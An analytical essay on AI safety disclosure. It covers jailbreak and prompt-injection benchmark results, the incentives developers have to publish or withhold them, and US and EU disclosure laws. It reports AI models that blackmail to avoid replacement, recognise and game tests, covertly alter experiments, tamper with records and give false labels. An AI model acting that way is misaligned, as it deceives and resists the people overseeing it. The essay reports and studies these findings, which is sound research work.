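In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, concludes that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

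In that evaluation, DeepSeek's models also responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts and the American models to 8%, GovConExec reports. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the 8% is an average for a group of models, which can hide big differences between them. FAR.AI later found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two American models and none in two others, so an average would not have accurately described any of the four.

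NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which CAISI and the UK's AISI released jointly in July 2026, is harder to use for comparing safeguards. Its title names only Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a test of turning browser flaws into exploits, GLM-5.2 (another Chinese model) scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

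The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for this test to measure maximum ability. They found that Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive hacking. The Decoder's account gives no matching result for the American models with their safeguards on, so readers can't compare how well the safeguards work. They could conclude either that the American models are more dangerous because they are better at hacking, or that Kimi K3 is more dangerous because it helps anyone who asks. The institutes had a sensible reason for their approach, since anyone can download Kimi K3 and strip out its safeguards, whereas outsiders can't do that to a closed American model.

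CAISI tests the safeguards of American models, but for Fable 5 the public has only Anthropic's description of CAISI's verdict. The closest thing to a public CAISI report on American models' safeguards is a paper it published with AISI, Gray Swan and several developers. According to NIST, the paper draws on a large public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents, and it describes how well current leading models resisted.

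Even when comparing models' abilities, the result depends on who picks the tests. CAISI judged in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap between American and Chinese models, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out. At least one CAISI test, PortBench, is not public, according to NIST. Keeping it private stops developers from training on it but also stops outsiders from checking whether it favours some models.

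The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. But its article also says CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, a result that an agency interested only in bad news about China could have left out.

### How the choice of attack and setting changes a ranking

Cisco's tests of 15 closed models show how much room there is for choosing a convenient number. These are the attack success rates for five models, one of them in two settings:

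| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

GPT-5.4 resisted attacks better than Gemini 3 Pro both with single prompts and in conversations, but the size of the gap depends on which test is reported. It was about 15 percentage points with single prompts and 49 in conversations. Google would look much better if it published only Gemini 3 Pro's single-prompt result, an attack success rate of 18.10%. OpenAI would also gain from publishing only its single-prompt result, because attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded nine times as often in conversations.

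Other models rank very differently on single prompts and in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had one of the two highest attack success rates in this table for single prompts, but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations. Amazon could cite the conversation results to truthfully advertise it as the most resistant model in Cisco's study, while a rival could cite the fact that a third of single-prompt attacks succeeded.

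Gemini 3 Pro looks safer than Grok 4.1 Fast in single-prompt tests, whether Grok's reasoning is on or off. In conversations, Gemini looks safer if Grok's reasoning is off but much less safe if it is on. People using an app built on Grok may not know which setting the app's maker chose. Cisco wants developers to publish how such settings affect safety. It also recommends a manual review of any model whose single-prompt and conversation rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models.

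Small reversals in these rankings mean little. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2 with single prompts and slightly worse in conversations (24.68% against 23.50%). But Cisco had only about 466 conversational attacks per model, from fewer than 100 conversations per model, so chance could easily produce a difference of about one point.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains when customers believe that a model's own safeguards are not enough. The title of its paper says that frontier closed models "collapse" in longer conversations. This fairly describes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok with reasoning off, but eight of the 15 models had attack success rates of 16.2% or lower. Readers can check the title against the data because Cisco published both rates for every model. Cisco chose many of its prompts because they were already known to work, and it tested models without the extra filters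 a finished product might have, so the rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed.

### Which findings do journalists repeat?

Most people hear of findings through the news, which leaves out still more of them. If journalists covered half of Whisk's 24 published findings and one of Ladle's six, newspaper readers would know of 12 flaws in Whisk and one in Ladle, although red-teamers had found twice as many in Ladle as in Whisk.

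When DeepSeek's R1 was new, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked. The finding deserved attention because, by the rule of three, a model that fails 50 times out of 50 probably blocks no more than about 6% of such prompts. But a reader who knew only the 100% figure could not tell whether R1 was unusually bad without other models' rates on the same prompts. The researchers had those rates and described other leading models as at least partly resistant.

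Journalists can also emphasize different results from the same data. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* focused on one, which measures how often AI agents cheat at their tasks, and its headline was good news for OpenAI and Anthropic. iAfrica's headline reported the poor results of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Both headlines were accurate, though neither could cover all the results.

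Companies influence what reporters notice. Baack and colleagues cite an analysis by Nielsen that found industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI and reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. They also cite a study of three newspapers that reached a milder conclusion, so this is probably truer of some outlets than others.

### MLCommons: the same attacks, but only on open models

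If one tester runs the same attacks on every model and publishes all the results, differences in how hard testers search and what they publish largely disappear. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons tried this with eight open-weight models.

Researchers tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each model received every request first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge decided which answers were unsafe. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for rewritten ones. MLCommons calls the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

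Maple and colleagues name all eight models and report an overall grade and a Resilience Gap for each. They chose the models by a fixed rule, taking the most downloaded ones on one hosting service, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. The rule removed much of their freedom to pick convenient targets.

The rule excludes closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. OpenAI and Google appear in the results only through their open-weight models, and Anthropic doesn't appear at all. The benchmark therefore can't help anyone choose between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. MLCommons plans to include closed models later, and any developer that can refuse publication will then be able to withhold a bad result.

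MLCommons also withholds each model's results for particular kinds of harm. Unsafe answers about indiscriminate weapons rose from 3.65% to 17.85% across the group, one of the largest increases, but readers can't tell which models accounted for the rise. Maple and colleagues argue that results this sensitive need reliable margins of error, which they could not yet calculate. For weapons, they expect to keep publishing only the combined figure.

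In a human-labelled sample, the automated judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe answers that often throughout the benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one was safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so the sample must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole. Outsiders can't tell how often the judge was wrong about any one model. Errors that affect all models equally don't change their ranking, but the judge might be less accurate on one model's style of answer than on another's.

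The Resilience Gap, the increase in a model's unsafe answers under attack, can mislead if a developer quotes it alone. Suppose attacks raise Whisk's unsafe answers from 1% to 10%, while Ladle gives unsafe answers 20% of the time with or without an attack. Whisk has a gap of nine points and Ladle has a gap of zero, yet Ladle is twice as likely to help the attacker. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in response to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, which would not show that they are safer. MLCommons bases its grades on the share of unsafe answers, so Ladle would not appear safer than Whisk.

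Developers could also train their models for the test. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret, but the techniques come from existing research and practice, and the 264 requests come from a public practice set. MLCommons intends to draw future requests from a private set. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because the researchers had used a version of it to write some of the attacks they tried on it. They noticed this afterwards, kept the result and calculated that removing those attacks would not change the grade.

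People from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia co-wrote the paper, and two of the eight models are Google's. The fixed selection rule limits how much an author could favor an employer, but MLCommons showed preliminary results to members of its working group before publication, and outsiders can't see what changed.

### Gray Swan: a wide comparison by a firm that the developers pay

Gray Swan's tracker reports results by name for both closed and open models. On the cheating test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a rate of 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, iAfrica reports. Two other Google models did best on a test of prompt injection (attacks through planted text), where attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. A single ranking of developers, or a tracker that tested only one model from each, would have hidden this variation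 in Google's results.

Gray Swan's injection figures count a model as compromised if any of up to 15 attacks works. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, 94.3%. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have worked about 17% of the time. A reader who compared the 94.3% with another tester's rate per attempt would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the models.

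Gray Swan works for many of the companies it ranks. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The firm also sells software that protects AI systems, which gives it a reason to make them look vulnerable. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.

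The results partly support that claim. Google and xAI are clients, and their models were among those that cheated most. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks, and its model came last on prompt injection. But OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on the cheating test. They may have earned those results, and nothing public suggests otherwise, but a reader who distrusts the ranking would need another tester without these ties to repeat the test.

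Paying clients may have a subtler advantage. In a press release announcing new investment, Gray Swan (2026) wrote that developers had built its benchmarks into their safety testing before release. A developer that sees how its unreleased model fails Gray Swan's tests can fix those failures before the public tracker measures them. Fixing them is the purpose of safety testing, and some of the improvement will carry over to other attacks. But if the tracker uses similar tests, a client's score will probably overstate how well its model resists attacks that Gray Swan never tried. A developer that isn't a client may be seeing the tracker's attacks for the first time. Researchers could test how much this matters by running new attacks from a different source on the same models and checking whether the ranking changes.

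### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a paid intermediary. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Unusually, neither company chose all the tests its own models faced.

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported problems with the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons, with little resistance. OpenAI found that Claude was more vulnerable than its own models to certain jailbreaks, and that in tests of factual accuracy Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time to avoid making a false statement. Anthropic also reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with its safety goals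 than Anthropic's own models. That finding is more credible because reporting it was against Anthropic's interest.

The arrangement did not put the models on fully equal terms. Each company designed its own tests, so the models could not all be ranked on the same set of attacks. A developer is also likely to have used some of its tests while building its own models, in which case its models have been exposed to those tests and a rival's have not. Anthropic admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used external tools. Companies that hold damaging results about each other also have a reason to soften what they say in public. The published criticism was not gentle, but outsiders can't know whether either company left anything out.

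### Identical tests on models that recognise them

Even a uniform test may not compare models fairly if some of them detect that it is a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that American models have often detected tests, and that Chinese models have nearly caught up within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

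A model that suspects it is being tested could skew a jailbreak comparison in either direction. It may refuse more carefully than it would with a real customer and so look safer than it is, or it may decide that a fictional request is harmless, answer it, and look less safe. If Whisk recognises half of the tests and Ladle recognises none, the same prompts measure Ladle's ordinary behaviour but a mix of Whisk's ordinary behaviour and its behaviour under test. Testers can partly check for this by reporting how often each model mentioned being tested and comparing its answers in those cases with the rest, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

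## Does a developer lose by disclosing more than its rivals?

A developer that publishes most of its findings can look worse than a secretive rival, as Whisk's developer did beside Ladle's. Economic theory suggests that the secretive one should lose, because customers ought to assume that a company with good results would publish them. But the theory assumes conditions that AI developers only partly meet. In the best-documented case, Anthropic got bad headlines because of its openness, but there is little sign that it lost customers.

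### Why silence should count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. In one example from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

Suppose five developers sell cooking assistants and have all run the same safety test, with scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which. If no developer publishes its score, customers value every assistant at the average, 50.

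1. The developer with 90 publishes, because customers would otherwise treat its assistant as a 50.
2. The four silent developers now average 40, so the one with 70 publishes.
3. The remaining three average 30, so the one with 50 publishes.
4. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes.
5. Only the developer with 10 remains, and customers can work out its score whether it publishes or not.

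Economists call this unravelling. The developer with 30 would have preferred that nobody published, but once the better developers have published, staying silent would leave it valued at 20.

For this to work, customers must know that each developer has results and draw the right conclusion when one doesn't publish them. The published results must also be truthful. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, lists an audit as one reason to believe them. Customers also need a common scale for comparing results, which they seldom have when each developer designs its own jailbreak test.

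All developers will publish only if they also lose nothing by doing so, and even a small loss keeps some silent. Suppose developers' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and each loses 0.1 by publishing. If everyone below some threshold *t* stays silent, the silent developers' average quality is *t*/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − 0.1 = *t*/2. This gives *t* = 0.2, so the worst fifth of developers stay silent. An AI developer that publishes might use up staff time, help attackers, expose itself to lawsuits and face a week of embarrassing press coverage.

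### When customers can't tell whether results exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that a silent manager knows anything. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains why this uncertainty stops the unravelling. Some silent sellers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so buyers would be wrong to assume the worst of every silent seller. Sellers with bad news can therefore stay silent without being identified.

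Suppose again that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, but each developer has only a 50% chance of having test results. Publishing is free. Let *t* be the value customers put on a silent developer. A developer with results publishes them if its quality is above *t* and otherwise stays silent.

Half of all developers are silent because they have no results, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 0.5*t* of all developers are silent because their results are below *t*, and their average quality is *t*/2. Customers who reason correctly value silence at the average across everyone who is silent:

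*t* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*t*)

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0. The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

Developers with results below 0.414 therefore stay silent, and customers value them at 0.414. About 71% of all developers are silent in this example, and 29% of the silent ones are hiding results. A developer with a quality of 0.1 benefits greatly, because customers value it at 0.414. Developers that have no results are worse off, because customers also value them at 0.414 although their average quality is 0.5.

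The threshold falls as customers become more certain that a developer has results. If *p* is the chance that a developer has results and *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*, the threshold is *s* ÷ (1 + *s*). The threshold is 0.24 when *p* is 90% and 0.09 when *p* is 99%.

When a large AI developer launches its best model, customers can be almost certain that it ran some safety tests, but they usually can't know whether it ran a particular unusual one. Dye's model therefore predicts strong pressure to publish the results of standard tests and very little pressure to publish a bad result from a test that outsiders haven't heard of.

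### How far do people distrust silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game played for cash. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate.

If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1. Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If senders withhold 1s and 2s, for example, the withheld numbers average 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 rewards them for withholding. Senders seem to have known this, because how much they withheld depended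 strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were correct on average.

Receivers knew that the sender had seen a number, so they were mistaken to trust a sender who stayed silent as if there might be nothing to report. AI customers probably get less feedback than the players who learned from this mistake, because hidden test results rarely come out later. But a bank choosing an AI model can hire experts, which nobody in the game could do.

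If some customers don't treat silence as a bad sign, the unravelling stops even when everyone knows that results exist. Suppose half of customers assume that a silent developer is average, at 0.5, and the other half reason correctly and value it at *t*/2. Silence is then worth 0.25 + *t*/4 on average. Setting this equal to *t* gives a threshold of one third, so the worst third of developers stay silent. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

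### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic published a bad result that Dye's model predicts it would hide. The system card for Claude Opus 4, in a passage Willison quotes, described a test in which Opus 4 had access to fictional emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The prompt also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of trials even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

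Few people outside Anthropic could have known about this test, so leaving it out probably wouldn't have harmed the company. Publishing it led to headlines such as PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. That headline also quoted an outside researcher who had found more strategic deception in Opus 4 than in any other leading model they had studied. Unlike the deception finding, the 84% blackmail rate came with no comparison to rival models, so readers could easily have concluded that only Claude resorted to blackmail.

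A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported similar tests on 16 models from several developers, with 100 trials per model in each condition. In one condition, the model was instructed to serve American interests, but its fictional employer was changing direction and would replace it with a model that shared the employer's new aims. In another, the model had no assigned goal and faced only replacement by a better model with the same aims.

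| Model | Blackmail rate with conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

Anthropic said the behaviour was not specific to Claude, and the rates in tests with conflicting goals support this. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models had behaved similarly and gave those rates, so the press did cover the comparison.

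The blackmail rates when models faced only replacement are less favorable to Anthropic. This condition is the closest to the test that produced the 84% figure, because in both the new model shared the old one's aims. Opus 4 had the highest rate of all 16 models in this condition, and GPT-4.1 didn't blackmail anyone. Anthropic published both sets of results, but the chart that opens its post, which Willison reproduced, shows only the condition in which rivals' rates are closest to Claude's.

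The method may also have made Claude look worse than its rivals. Anthropic's researchers built the scenarios by repeatedly rewording the prompts until Opus 4 and an older Claude model misbehaved more often, but they did not do the same with GPT-4.1 or Gemini.

No public evidence suggests that OpenAI or Google had run a blackmail test before Anthropic published its result. They were probably silent because they had no results, as in Dye's model, but anyone who took their silence as a sign that their models would never blackmail people was wrong.

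### What the test can't show

Anthropic openly said that the scenario was artificial. The researchers blocked the ethical ways for the model to achieve its goal, so it had to either fail or cause harm. They also put the affair and the planned shutdown close together in a short set of emails, which may have prompted the model to use everything it had read. When they removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. Anthropic knew of no real-world case of this behaviour at the time.

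It is also unclear how Opus 4 would have acted if the situation had been real. In a separate run of 500 trials, the researchers told the model to decide first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests the tests could understate the problem, though a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

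In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the test, never resorting to blackmail. A longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also called *Teaching Claude Why*, shows why some of those scores are weaker evidence than others. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can hide a problem without doing much to fix it.

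Anthropic didn't train its other released models on those scenarios, so their scores of zero are stronger evidence. But the test has been famous since 2025, and newer models may have been trained on text about it.

heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* described the problem in 2026 as "now considered solved". That goes further than Anthropic, which wrote that its auditing still can't rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. The article's headline was still about why Claude had blackmailed software developers, a year after Anthropic showed that its rivals' models did it too.

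### Testing rivals from the start

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, included rivals' results alongside Claude's from the outset. It tested models from six developers in new simulations, with 20 runs per model in the first two cases below.

- At a fictional AI company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to in 11 runs. Only one other model, Kimi K2.6, made any covert change, and it did so once.
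- On the laptop of a founder hiding a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
- When models had to label whether another AI had followed instructions, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 11.1% of the time. The wrong labels became much rarer when the researchers reversed what the labels would be used for.

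Publishing every developer's results together makes it harder for journalists to present a common failure as one company's. But two of the five authors work at Anthropic, and Google and DeepSeek had no say in the tests. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make that model fail.

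### Have customers or regulators punished openness?

There is little good evidence about how customers respond to disclosure. Anthropic grew enormously after the blackmail story, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Growth slowed that quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes to stronger competition from OpenAI, disappointing Claude models, customers' dislike of Anthropic's data retention and perhaps the season. He doesn't mention published safety failures. It's therefore unlikely that disclosure drove away many customers, but we can't tell whether Anthropic would have grown faster or slower if it had disclosed less.

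Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks safety has helped the company because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in saying so. His argument is also about having safe models, whereas the blackmail result showed customers a model that was hard to control.

The press also criticises developers for failing to disclose. Fortune (2025) noted in its May coverage of the blackmail test that Anthropic had launched its models with a full safety report, while Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for late or missing ones. However, readers would probably remember the blackmail better than this comparison.

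The US order against Fable 5 followed a private report from Amazon, not a public disclosure by Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale after OpenAI disclosed that testers had found universal jailbreaks. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they give developers little reason to expect regulators to ban a model because of a frank system card.

### Do safety indexes reward disclosure?

Safety indexes reward disclosure more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected public documents and company survey responses up to 3 June, just before Fable 5 came out. Seven experts then graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades.

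Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas, partly because the institute judged it relatively transparent. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. The institute also credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The rewards were modest. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the promises that leading developers had weakened and reported that the winner had received "only a C+".

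eWeek also points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. A company that publishes little gives reviewers little to credit, so of two equally safe developers, the quieter one will probably get the lower grade. That is a useful incentive, and close to what Grossman and Milgrom thought customers would do unprompted. But it also means that nobody should cite the index as independent proof that open developers have safer models.

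### What happens to a company's share price?

For ordinary software, Telang and Wattal (2007) directly measured how news of a flaw in a product affects the company's share price. Their event study compared the share price after the news with the price that general market movements would predict. On average, the price was about 0.6% lower than predicted, so a share that normally moves with the market would rise by only 0.4% when the market rose by 1%. The loss was larger when the company had no patch ready.

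That result shows what a publicly known flaw costs, whoever announces it. A developer deciding whether to publish needs to compare the cost of announcing the flaw with the expected cost of staying silent. If its own announcement would cost it 0.6% and exposure by somebody else would cost 3%, staying silent is cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. The chance may well be lower than that for a flaw found in an unusual internal test.

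AI failures also differ from the flaws in the study. For most of them, a company could not have a patch ready. But investors may already expect every model to have jailbreaks. If so, disclosing one more should hardly move the share price.

Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, when Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted the initial public offering, so testing whether disclosure lowers its share price will take time. If the unexplained part of a share's daily movement is typically about 3%, it would take around 100 announcements to distinguish an average loss of 0.6% from chance.

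### Is disclosure a form of marketing?

A sceptic could argue that alarming findings are good for business, because a model capable of blackmail sounds like a powerful product. Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives this some support. The 335-page filing warns that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* says the filing repeatedly ties the dangers to the opportunity, arguing that Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer.

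Companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks, but Anthropic's is exceptionally long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down. In his view, it mentions the risk to humanity only briefly and mostly treats controlling AI as a routine problem, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. He thinks the danger is very serious, so he was likely to find the warnings too mild anyway. But if danger were simply good advertising, Anthropic would have little reason to tone it down for investors.

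Disclosure more plausibly makes a developer look candid. A developer that publishes its own failures shows customers that it looks for them, and customers may then trust its good results more. This works only if some of the published failures damage the developer's image. The May 2025 blackmail result did so, since Anthropic published it without a rival's figure that might have made it look less bad. Anthropic looks less candid for its omissions from its public risk report, which made its monitoring look stronger.

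Even an unflattering result can improve a developer's image a little. The Claude models that gave false labels in the 2026 study often did so to stop future models from learning to help with mass surveillance, which some customers may admire. Disclosing a mundane mistake is better evidence of candour, because nobody would do it to impress anyone. In a September 2025 note in its system card for Opus 4, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had published incorrect figures for a coding test.

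## Which disclosure rules exist, and which are proposed?

A developer that publishes its own bad results takes a risk that rivals can avoid by staying silent. A law that made all developers report the same facts would remove that disadvantage. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on what large developers must disclose about safety, but none of these laws requires a developer to publish a particular jailbreak or every failed test.

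### What the laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act is binding, but the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with it, is voluntary.

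| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Test results | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Detailed results to the EU's AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | To the AI Office |
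| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Specific ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to publish every jailbreak or failed test | No | No | No | No |

The state laws share much of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so even a highly capable model trained with less is not covered. They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

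When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in the system card. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

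If a hired firm finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, the developer could hardly summarise its assessment honestly without mentioning it. But the laws don't require the developer to publish the number of attempts, the success rate or the firm's name. It could write that testers found weaknesses, that it fixed them and that the remaining risk is low. Readers would learn little more from this than from the cooking assistant's system card.

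The incident rules are even less likely to lead to disclosure of a jailbreak, because most categories of reportable incident require actual harm. A California State Assembly analysis lists this requirement among the changes that narrowed SB 53 before it passed. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 harmed nobody, so it would not have qualified. One category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour, so Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's simulations would not have qualified either.

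All three states exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public will not see them. State agencies will instead publish yearly reports that combine the incidents and remove names, so readers may learn how many incidents happened but won't be able to compare developers.

In one respect, the state laws are stricter than the industry's severity ratings. They exempt risks posed by information only if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Anthropic's main defence after the Amazon report, that weaker AI models could do the same things, would not fit this exemption.

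New York could require more disclosure without a new law. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office may consider extra publication requirements, which could include attempt counts or retest results.

### Do bans on misleading claims encourage silence?

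All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A developer that knew of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons but announced that testers had found none would be taking a clear legal risk. The risk is less clear if the developer announced only that experts had tested the model for thousands of hours. A court would have to decide whether that statement, even if true, was misleading.

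*What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that such a ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The laws partly address this by exempting good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers also have to publish their summaries, so they can't stay completely silent. They can still omit details that no rule requires, which are often the most useful for judging a safety claim.

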